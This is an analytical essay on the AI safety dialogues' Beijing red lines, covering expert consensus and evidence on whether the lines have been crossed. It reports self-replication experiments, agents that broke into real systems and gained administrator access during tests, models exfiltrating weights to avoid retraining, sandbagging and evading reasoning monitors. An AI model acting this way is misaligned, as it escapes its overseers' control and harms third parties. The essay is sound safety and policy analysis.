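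Several jurisdictions address loss of control, but their thresholds all differ. Ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates say that AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales limits self-replication and asks for kill switches. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice requires developers not to proceed under certain conditions.

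The mismatch is better evidence that most of these governments have no law they could add a Beijing line to than that they would reject one, although a critic could conclude from it that the scientists' priorities are not the world's. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions are most common where criminal law or online safety law already had a place for them. A country with no advanced developer also has nobody at home to stop from building a dangerous model.

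The researchers found that national practice largely cannot supply the raw material for a treaty on red lines. This finding is more credible because it is inconvenient for one of the five authors, Caio Machado, who works at The Future Society, which co-leads the Global Call. The mapping has gaps. It leaves out defence and national security, where governments may keep their rules on weapons and cyberattacks, and it records what a text requires, not what happens. A Japanese expert told the researchers that the recipients of a ministry's guidance take it to mean "obey", though it counts as non-binding. The researchers also chose the 20 jurisdictions deliberately, so the results may not apply to other countries.

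### What unanimity hides

A unanimous statement can mislead even if nobody chose the participants to suit the conclusion. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) made this argument in *The Limits of Consensus* about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments. They thought the panel's emphasis on consensus fixed policymakers' attention on numerical estimates of expected outcomes and could exclude or play down more extreme possibilities.

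Their main example was sea-level rise. Hulme writes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that critics thought the panel's 2007 projections were too low because its authors had discounted new, still uncertain research on how ice sheets behave. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter responding to Oppenheimer and colleagues, accuses them of several misleading statements, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the panel to understate the risk.

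The AI dialogues concentrate on extreme possibilities, so they are unlikely to repeat this error. But the climate dispute shows that two objections to the dialogues conflict. Bommasani (2025) observes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. If the organisers invited a cross-section of the field and still needed everyone's signature, the statement would probably leave those risks out. Critics who want sceptics invited must therefore give up unanimity or accept a statement that omits the dangers the meeting was called to discuss.

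Unanimity also hides how strongly people agree. Beatty explains in *Consensus* that in the IPCC, as in many other groups, "consensus" means that nobody openly objects, not that everybody agrees. If all 24 signatories in Beijing had been certain about the line on weapons, but ten had privately doubted the line on power seeking, the published list would have been the same.

Beatty and the political theorist Alfred Moore go further. They think that requiring consensus is harmful because it encourages experts to agree too early to protect the group's authority. In their view, a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the discussion, which improves when the others have to take a minority seriously. They propose "deliberative acceptance" instead. After a proper debate, all the members accept a position as the group's, even if some still think it wrong, and the group reports how many disagree,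 so dissenters don't have to pretend to believe it.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon doubts that expert meetings settle scientific disputes. She studied medical consensus conferences, where panels of experts publish a joint verdict on questions such as whether a drug works. According to Wilde's review of her book *Making Medical Knowledge*, Solomon found that the conferences tended to take place after the controversy was over. The panel received a report on the evidence that seemed to determine the answer in advance, and its job was to announce the result with authority. Scientists who want to settle a controversy usually gather more evidence instead.

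If Solomon is right, the Beijing meeting came too early, because researchers were still arguing and the participants had no agreed test results to announce. They could announce a shared concern, but their signatures were not evidence that the concern was justified.

Wilde thinks Solomon underrates discussion. Conferences on the same medical question have sometimes reached conflicting conclusions, so the evidence cannot always have settled the answer beforehand. Experts also have to judge whether a result from one group of patients applies to another, and discussion may help with that. AI testers similarly have to judge whether a model that copied itself on an isolated network could do so on the open internet. Scientists from several countries could usefully discuss that, but they would need test results.

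### When agreement is still evidence

None of these critics thinks expert agreement is worthless. In *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, Solomon writes that experts are more likely than others to be right, and that their agreement can be extra evidence for a conclusion, provided people have reason to trust their integrity as well as their knowledge. It also matters who is in the group. Hulme cites an experiment in which random groups of similarly qualified experts reached quite different conclusions from the same evidence.

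The philosopher Boaz Miller has proposed that a consensus is a mark of knowledge when the people who agree share standards of evidence, come from varied social backgrounds, and have different lines of evidence that seem to point the same way. These conditions are meant to rule out other explanations for the agreement, such as shared interests or a shared mistake.

The dialogues meet the condition of varied backgrounds better than most expert groups do. Chinese and American scientists work under rival governments and have different funders, so a common national interest is unlikely to explain why both signed. Their agreement is less reassuring if some participants cannot depart far from their government's position. The signatories also vary less in their prior opinions about extreme risk, which is where variety matters most to sceptics.

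The joint statements do worse on common standards, since two people can accept every word of a red line and still disagree about whether a system has crossed it. Whether different kinds of evidence agree depends on the red line. Researchers can test a model's ability to copy itself, but nobody has a comparable test for "unduly" increasing its power. By Miller's conditions, agreement on the replication line should therefore count for more than agreement on the power line.

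Pham's *Consensus and Collaboration in Contemporary Scientific Practice* distinguishes a consensus that adds up separate opinions from one that people produce by working together, and argues that trust in the second kind should depend partly on how well the group collaborated. The Beijing statement is of the second kind, but outsiders cannot judge how well the group collaborated because the talks are private.

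### Procedures with published rules

Other groups of experts give a fuller account of how they reach their conclusions. The table sets them beside the dialogues.

| Procedure | Who takes part | How it records dissent | Does it draw lines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety dialogues | Scientists invited by the organisers | It doesn't | Yes |
| UN climate panel | Experts nominated by governments and organisations | Graded terms for uncertainty, alternative interpretations, dissenting comments, rare minority reports | No, it describes evidence |
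| International AI Safety Report (2025) | 96 experts, including nominees of 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN | Notes disagreements in the text | No, it describes evidence |
| Singapore Consensus (2025 and 2026) | Over 100 experts, from 11 countries in 2025 and 13 in 2026 | Revises drafts after feedback, with no mention of recorded dissent | No, it sets research priorities |
| NeurIPS proposal (2025) | Researchers at a large AI conference | Debates, and surveys before and after the conference | No, but it would advise on tests and thresholds |

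The climate panel has the most elaborate rules. A bureau of experts chooses the authors from the nominees, considering their expertise, region, gender, institution and discipline. The authors try to agree by discussion, without voting. If they can't agree, they use standard terms tied to ranges of probability, or describe the competing interpretations. Outsiders review the drafts in several rounds. Governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

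These safeguards take time. The panel publishes a full assessment about every five years, whereas the scientists in London drafted and signed their statement in three days and were forecasting cyberattack abilities for the following year. Members also rarely use the option of a minority report, which limits the formal protection for dissent. Hulme notes that participants and observers disagree about whether the panel's conclusions give the full range of expert opinion or only the lowest common denominator.

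The panel describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. Governments, not the panel, agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2°C. This division of labour answers the legitimacy objection, since scientists estimate the effects of each level of warming and governments decide how much to accept. The equivalent for AI would be for scientists to measure how often a model can copy itself and for governments to decide whether to set the red line at any success or at a 50% success rate.

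The International AI Safety Report comes closest to the climate panel's role. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and Bengio led the writing. Its authors include all four founders of the dialogues, but also the committed sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor. The sceptics could take part because the authors did not have to agree about everything, whereas people who signed the Beijing list could not record their reservations. Bommasani gives the example of models whose weights anyone can download. The report records broad agreement that people should judge such models by the extra risk they add, and disagreement about how large that risk currently is.

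The Singapore Consensus came out of a conference hosted by Singapore. In 2026 the organisers compiled a draft from the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research priorities, sent it to all participants, and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. Contributors came from governments, companies and universities, and included officials from India, Japan and South Korea. The final document is meant to reflect "points of broad consensus", a looser standard than requiring every signatory to accept every line, and it states that it is "not a policy document". *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by Singaporean officials who worked on the 2025 edition, likewise presents it as a shared research agenda. Rivals give up little by agreeing on what to study, which helps to explain why so many companies took part.

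Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best available summary of the evidence but thinks no existing body is set up to build consensus on AI policy. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a yearly conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, to do this through a permanent working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after each one. The surveys would answer the objection to selection most directly, since they would measure how far the field agrees without anyone choosing whom to invite.

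The proposal also addresses a task the dialogues have left undone. Its two suggested topics are which tests of AI models researchers should trust and how to design thresholds. Some researchers defend thresholds based on computing power, some consider them a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside other measures. However, many NeurIPS attendees work for AI companies, and the conference depends heavily on those companies' money. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, but such rules would not help the countries that feel excluded, because a conference of AI researchers has no better claim than the dialogues to decide how much harm is tolerable.

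The United Nations has a stronger claim to draw the lines. All 193 member states established its scientific panel on AI by resolution, and the panel's 40 researchers come from different regions and disciplines. It published its first assessment in July 2026. Finlay expects the panel to build the evidence and a separate UN dialogue between governments to turn that evidence into direction for policymakers. In 2025 Bommasani was unsure what the panel would do, and thought remarks by President Trump might have put its role in jeopardy.

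The procedures in the table that accommodate disagreement don't set red lines, which is probably part of why people who disagree will join them. Replacing the dialogues with one of these procedures would answer the critics by leaving the red lines to governments, and the two governments that matter most have been slow to agree on any.

The dialogues could adopt some of these methods without giving up their lines. The organisers could hold a separate ballot on each line and publish the totals, with a short explanation from anyone who voted against. The ballot would need to be secret, because a Chinese scientist with close ties to the government or an American whose employer builds the models might not dissent under their own name. Governments would learn much more from votes of 24 to 0 on weapons and 14 to 10 on power seeking than from two lines with the same 24 signatures.

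## Have any of the lines been crossed?

Nobody is responsible for deciding whether an AI system has crossed a Beijing line, so researchers have made their own judgments. They have tested the replication line most thoroughly. Two teams seemed for a while to contradict each other about it, because one had tested whether a system could copy itself onto a machine it was given, and the other had tested whether it could also acquire the machine.

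### Copying on a machine provided

In December 2024, nine months after the Beijing meeting, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai declared the line crossed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested two systems built on models whose weights anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with roughly 70 billion parameters. They told each system to replicate itself on the machine it was running on and then left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate copy was running at the end and worked like the original. The Qwen system succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama system in five of ten.

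Neither system ever refused, and most of the failures were clumsy mistakes. In three trials the Llama system never identified what copying itself involved, and in another failed trial a system shut down the program running its own model because it detected a possible conflict.

The second study was larger and set a somewhat harder task. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested whether 32 systems could log in to a second virtual machine and set up a working copy of themselves there. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials, though one passage of the paper counts nine. The best two succeeded seven times, and a system with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. Systems that scored higher on a general test of ability also copied themselves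 more often (correlation 0.69). Judging by the release dates of the successful models, the Fudan researchers think the ability may have existed by June 2024, three months after the scientists in Beijing had declared it a red line.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models in the same period and reported minimal risk. Their tests mostly covered separate tasks, such as obtaining a computer or installing some other, smaller model. Pan and colleagues suspected that the companies had not brought out their models' full abilities, but could not check because the companies had published too little about the software connecting the models to their tools. The Fudan team also chose models that could reach their own weights, which models running on their owners' private servers normally cannot do.

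The Fudan definition requires a working copy "on a target device which it has access to". The researchers supplied the device and the login details, so no system had to break in, pay for anything or hide. Xudong Pan, the first author of both papers, signed the July 2025 Shanghai statement, which contains no declaration that the self-replication line has been crossed.

### Taking the ability apart

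The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, set a wider task in its RepliBench tests (2025), which cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access afterwards. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying time on a cloud provider's computers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves and keep access. AISI concluded that they were unlikely to manage it in real conditions.

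A model can score well on each stage of a task and still be unlikely to complete all of them. If it managed each of four stages 60% of the time, independently, it would get through all four in about 13% of attempts. Scores also depend on how many attempts are allowed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks when one success in ten attempts was enough. Under that rule, a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts would score above 50%.

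AISI defines self-replication as copying that nobody explicitly prompted. The Fudan team told its models to copy themselves, so by that definition its trials showed some of the skills needed for self-replication but not self-replication itself. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by December 2025.

### The 2026 results

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research tested the two halves of the problem together. In more than 1,000 experiments, models had to break into another computer and leave a working copy of themselves running on it. The most successful open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, did both in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse.

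In one experiment, the researchers gave that model a single instruction on a machine in Canada. Within three hours it had copied itself to the United States, that copy had copied itself to Finland, and the copy in Finland had copied itself to India, where the researchers stopped the chain. Each copy broke into the next machine by itself.

The targets were easy. The researchers built each one with a single simple weakness and no defences, told the model where to find it, and made sure the machine was powerful enough to run the copy. Air and colleagues think the main remaining obstacle is probably finding such machines on the open internet. Live Science's report on the study, *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cites outside experts who worried less about AI running wild than about criminals automating known hacking techniques.

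Success rates rose steeply within a year. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in none of 47 runs, and its GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36.

Read literally, the Beijing line does not cover the highest of these scores. Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so it could not copy itself. Instead, 81% of the time, it installed an Alibaba model that is not "similar" to it in ability. The line does cover the weaker model that copied itself a third of the time.

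Refusals raise a similar difficulty. GPT-5.4 declined the task in 46 of 82 runs, and Air and colleagues left those runs out. Counting them as failures would have lowered its success rate from 33% to 15%. Leaving them out makes sense for a red line about ability, since a model that refuses may still be able to do the task. It makes less sense for a red line about behaviour, which is meant to make models refuse. The difference hardly matters for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them to stop refusing.

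The newest result is from Anthropic. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published in October 2026, Zhou and Freeman studied cheap household devices such as television boxes. They found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and stronger models could complete every step of self-replication in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they improve at their past rate. Copies on household devices might take days to double in number, but there would be no central point from which to shut them off.

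华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that GLM-5.2 spread a model across an isolated network to all eight devices in four of five runs and to seven in the other. The copied model had only 8 billion parameters and was not GLM-5.2 itself, so the objection about Opus 4.6 applies here too. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story, says that the researchers had removed some security steps.

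| Study | What counted as replication | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | A working copy on the same machine | 9 and 5 successes in ten trials |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | A working copy on a second machine, with login details supplied | 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once |
| AISI, 2025 | Copying without a prompt; tests covered the separate skills it needs | Over 60% on 11 tests, weak at the later stages |
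| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Breaking into a weak server and leaving a working copy of a model there | 33% for the best model copying itself, 81% for the best installing another |
| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | Spreading a model across devices in simplified tests | GLM-5.2 and stronger models succeeded, small models did not |

It is fair to conclude that several models anyone can download have crossed the Beijing line on copying, because its wording concerns what systems are able to do. A lenient reader can still defend all of them, since the line forbids copying without "explicit human approval and assistance", and in the main trials the researchers ordered the copy and prepared the machines. But testers have to ask for a copy before they can measure the ability, so on this reading no ordinary laboratory test could show a crossing.

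It is less clear whether models would copy themselves unasked. The second Fudan paper includes cases in which a system working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure. In another experiment they mention, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to obey harmful requests. It then tried to get its weights out in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison condition. Researchers constructed all of these situations, but real operators also put systems under pressure, threaten to replace them and shut them down.

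Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile stopped treating the ability to replicate as a reason to hold back a model. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first made replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, then downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from that set of thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases. A model from either company could cross the Beijing line without the company's policy requiring a response.

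### Self-improvement with permission

The first line also forbids systems that improve themselves, or create others at least as capable, without a person's approval and help. AI now writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, by May the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code it adopted, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

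Claude also does research when a person sets the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly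 to full-size models.

Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) summarised Anthropic's message as AI soon being able to advance itself without human involvement. Anthropic was more careful, writing that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. It still sees a large gap between Claude and people in choosing which goals to pursue. On this evidence, nobody has crossed the self-improvement half of the line, even on a strict reading, because people still choose the goals.

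The human contribution is shrinking, though. Anthropic took 129 moments when a person had steered a research session wrongly and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when people had done badly, so the figures do not show that models have better judgement in general, but the trend is towards less need for human direction.

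Approval can also become a formality without anyone crossing the line. In an invented example, an engineer might spend five hours a day reading 20 proposed changes, or 15 minutes on each. If AI raises the number to 160, the engineer has less than two minutes for each, or has to trust another AI system to read them. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes, and the company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up.

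In this example a person has explicitly approved everything, so the company could build a much more capable successor without breaking the Beijing rule. The signatories presumably feared a process that people could no longer understand or stop. An engineer can approve a change without understanding it, so checking for approval would not show how close a company had come to such a process.

### Break-ins during tests

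On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had been testing models' cybersecurity skills with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. Some of the agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes counts from AISI's report in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The testers ran one challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real targets. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

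Companies disclosed similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The testers had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the environment was real. Meta and Google confirmed that their own models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

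A UN-backed scientific panel also examined a case involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026) reports that agents gained administrator access during a security test. The panel blamed weak network isolation and monitoring, poor password handling, and the way developers train such systems.

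The Beijing line forbids systems that can, by themselves, carry out attacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The agents acted by themselves in the sense that no person directed the break-ins, although people had set them a hacking task. Serious financial losses are harder to establish, because the disclosures describe intrusions, data transfers and a malicious package but do not show that any victim lost a serious sum. If the line required an actual loss, these incidents would not prove that it had been crossed.

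But the line is about ability, so a system could cross it without having ruined a company. Someone with administrator access can usually delete or lock the data that a business depends on. The London scientists write, in the text reproduced by Tsinghua University, that the most advanced systems can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities within weeks when the company used it to help defenders.

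However, in AISI's 2025 tests on a simulated network, models struggled with attacks that required success at several stages in a row. Those models are more than a year old. The July incidents involved newer models acting against real organisations, and they make it hard to argue that no current system has the ability the signatories described.

The best-known hostile use came to light in late 2025. In an interview with the news site Transformer, Bengio pointed to attacks in which a group, allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's coding tool. People chose the targets, so the case is weak evidence that a red line on autonomous attacks has been crossed.

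The test break-ins are also the best evidence on power seeking, the only Beijing line about actions. An agent that gives itself administrator rights on another company's computers has more power than anybody granted it, and a strict reader would call that undue by definition. A lenient reader would say that the agents sought the access only to finish a task, and that it ended with the test. The motive is a weak defence, because researchers who worry about power seeking expect it to arise when systems seek access as a means to some other goal. The small scale and short duration are a better defence.

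### Laboratory help

The London statement of April 2026 contains the dialogues' most specific claims about weapons. The scientists write that, in controlled studies, AI gave people "substantial virology uplift" in writing laboratory protocols, compared with the internet alone. They add that by mid-2025 AI could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. They do not name the studies, but AISI's trends report contains closely matching results.

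AISI asked non-experts to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used advanced AI models as for those who used only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Because 4.7 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, the increase in the success rate depends on how well people do without AI. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol (a figure invented for illustration), the rate with AI would be about 54%, with an interval of 41% to 66%. If only 5% had, the rate with AI would be about 20%.

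Graders scored the protocols on a ten-point scale, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that a selection of them could work. AISI also reports that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that the best systems scored almost 90% higher on troubleshooting questions than experts with doctorates, who scored 44%.

These results support the London scientists' claim, and they seem to justify the word "substantially" in the Beijing line. "Design" fits less well, because recovering a virus is a standard research technique. AISI's 2025 evidence on design was mixed. Models could find the genetic sequences needed to make a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use as a tool, but struggled to put a whole one together. The London text is more worrying. Its signatories write that AI systems now outperform experts on tasks relevant to designing pathogens, and that models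 trained on genomes have already generated new organisms that can live.

Researchers cannot run the decisive experiment, which would mean asking people to design a weapon of mass destruction with and without AI. They have to rely on harmless tasks that use similar skills, so a developer can always reply that the real task is harder. There is therefore good evidence that AI has crossed a version of the weapons line, but not quite the version the signatories wrote.

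Companies have a partial defence if "AI system" includes the filters around a model, because they could argue that their products refuse dangerous requests and therefore help nobody. But AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. Getting help with biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. That is progress, but the safeguards still only make dangerous help harder to get.

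### Systems that mislead their testers

A system crosses the deception line if it can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four. Some of the evidence predates the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, where the scientists concentrated on this danger. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told that they would be replaced. This is closer to resisting control than to misleading anyone about it, and the models did it only sometimes, while the line requires consistent deception.

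The most relevant tests concern sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. AISI found that models can sandbag when told to, while performing normally on harmless tasks, and that they can do it subtly enough to fool automated monitors. Even open-weight models several generations behind the best could do it. AISI had not caught any model sandbagging without being told to, but its detection methods worked less well on harder tasks, partly because deliberate failures look much like genuine mistakes.

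Testing has become harder since then. Bengio told Transformer in early 2026 that early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested had turned theoretical concerns into observed ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document that accompanied the model, reports that it showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor did. According to the card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. But Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four break-ins.

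A successful deception of this kind would leave no record, because the people responsible for noticing it would be the ones deceived. Failing to catch a model is therefore weaker evidence that this line hasn't been crossed than it is for the other lines. Tests in which researchers order a model to sandbag are informative because the researchers know the truth in advance, but these tests show only that the model can deceive on request.

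The verb "cause" does not require intent, so the strictest reading could also cover the companies' 2024 replication tests. If Pan and colleagues were right that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had failed to bring out their models' abilities, the poor results caused the designers to misjudge how close their systems were to a red line.

### The verdicts side by side

The strict reading is more faithful to the lines on replication and cyberattacks, because the signatories wrote those lines about what systems are able to do. To conclude that the lines on power seeking, weapons and deception have been crossed, a strict reader has to stretch the meaning of a word in each ("unduly", "design" and "consistently", respectively).

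| Line | Strictest reading | Verdict | Loosest reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Can make a working copy of itself on a machine it is given | Crossed by December 2024 | Copies itself onto defended machines against its operators' wishes | Not shown |
| Self-improvement | Can build an equally capable system without a person's help, even with permission | Not yet, but closer each year | Does so without anyone's permission | Not crossed |
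| Power seeking | Takes any access that nobody gave it | Crossed by July 2026 | Gains lasting influence over people or institutions | Not shown |
| Weapon development | Makes non-experts much better at laboratory work that a weapon maker would also need | Crossed by 2025 | Helps someone design a working weapon of mass destruction | Not shown |
| Cyberattacks | Could cause serious losses by breaking into real systems without direction | Crossed by July 2026 | Has caused serious losses in an attack that no person directed | Not shown |
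| Deception | Can hide an ability from automated monitors when told to | Crossed by 2025 | Regularly misleads its developers about the other lines, unprompted | Not shown |

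## Did the statements change what others demand and do?

Many people have asked for limits on AI since the Beijing meeting. Ministers and company executives did so in Seoul ten weeks later, former heads of state in 2025, and company employees, UN officials and presidents in 2026. Some of their demands resemble the Beijing red lines, but that doesn't show that the Beijing statement influenced them. Researchers were warning about AI that copies itself well before the meeting in March 2024.

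### Four grades of evidence

Four kinds of evidence can link a later text to the scientists' statements.

| Grade | What it requires | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit citation | The people behind the later text name the Beijing statement, in the text or in material published with it | People also cite famous scientists in support of demands they would have made anyway |
| Same people | Someone who signed or organised a dialogue statement also wrote, signed or founded the later thing | Bengio and Russell would probably have campaigned for limits without any statement |
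| Same wording | The later text repeats a distinctive phrase | Both groups may have taken the phrase from an older source |
| Mere sequence | The later text came afterwards and covers the same subject | Everybody may be reacting to the same events |

A later text can receive several grades at once, but none of them proves that its drafters would have asked for something else without the Beijing meeting. It would be better evidence if a government repeated one of the scientists' more unusual demands, such as a third of research budgets for safety or an international audit as a condition of market access. The government would very probably have got that demand from the scientists or their close colleagues.

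### Seoul, ten weeks later

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a separate statement.

The Beijing statement had little influence on the company pledges. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic had published such a policy in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, before the Beijing meeting. The clearest link is Zhipu AI, the only company from mainland China among the sixteen. Its chief executive had signed the Beijing statement.

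The ministers came much closer to the Beijing wording. They warned that a system might evade human oversight through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". The Beijing red line forbids a system to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Researchers at METR were already writing about "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023, before either text. The rest of the ministers' phrase may come from the Beijing statement, although officials often write about explicit approval.

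How much the match proves depends on how common the phrase is. Suppose an observer starts out 20% confident that the Seoul drafters were borrowing from the Beijing text. If they were, there was a 50% chance of a phrase like this turning up, and if they were not, the chance was 10%. Seeing the phrase then raises the observer's confidence to 56%. If officials would have used such a phrase 25% of the time anyway, it rises only to 33%. (All these figures are invented.)

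Even if the drafters borrowed the phrase, the Seoul statement used it for a possible source of severe risk, while the Beijing statement used it for a system that should never exist. The ministers in Seoul promised to work with companies, civil society and academics on thresholds for such risks. Their warning about chemical and biological weapons covered only help for non-state actors, whereas "actors" in the Beijing statement could include governments. China attended the summit but is not among the 27 countries.

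Companies have since moved away from the Beijing statement. Anthropic and OpenAI have both stopped treating the ability to self-replicate as a reason to hold back a model. In *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, the announcement of the 2025 campaign, the organisers complain that nothing prevents a company from setting its Seoul thresholds too high or not setting them at all.

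### Signatories with access in China

The scientists had their best chance of direct influence in China, where they presented the Beijing statement to senior officials. But only the organisers have reported how the officials responded.

Six months later, TC260, the Chinese committee that sets cybersecurity standards, published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Its section on future risks includes AI systems that obtain outside resources, copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from people. The first two Beijing red lines also cover copying and power seeking, but Western researchers had discussed the two dangers together for years, and the committee did not credit the scientists.

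The China AI Safety and Development Association has a clearer connection to the statements. Chinese institutions launched it around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment, including Scott Singer, trace it to a small group of well-connected Chinese experts, some of whom had signed the dialogues' statements. Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, are the best known.

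The Carnegie researchers are less sure about motives. Some of the founders are clearly worried about extreme risks, but China also had a diplomatic reason to want an association, since other countries' institutes were already meeting without it. If the government mainly wanted a seat at those meetings, it would have backed the association even if no one had written red lines.

In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke publicly about the danger of losing control of AI, the fear behind at least three of the five Beijing lines. But Chinese officials had used this language before. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced on 18 October 2023, asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The scientists' first dialogue opened near Oxford the same day, so they cannot have been the source of the phrase. They may still have helped by giving officials Chinese experts who could explain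 how people might lose control, but that is a guess about private conversations.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has the strongest links to Beijing. In it, on 22 September 2025, as leaders arrived for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed.

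The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) started the campaign with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded and which had co-hosted the Oxford dialogue. All four founders of the dialogues signed, as did the Beijing Academy of AI, FAR.AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI). The organisers wanted support from a wider group than the scientists. Global Call for AI Red Lines' press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), presents the support of economists, diplomats and human rights leaders as a new phase.

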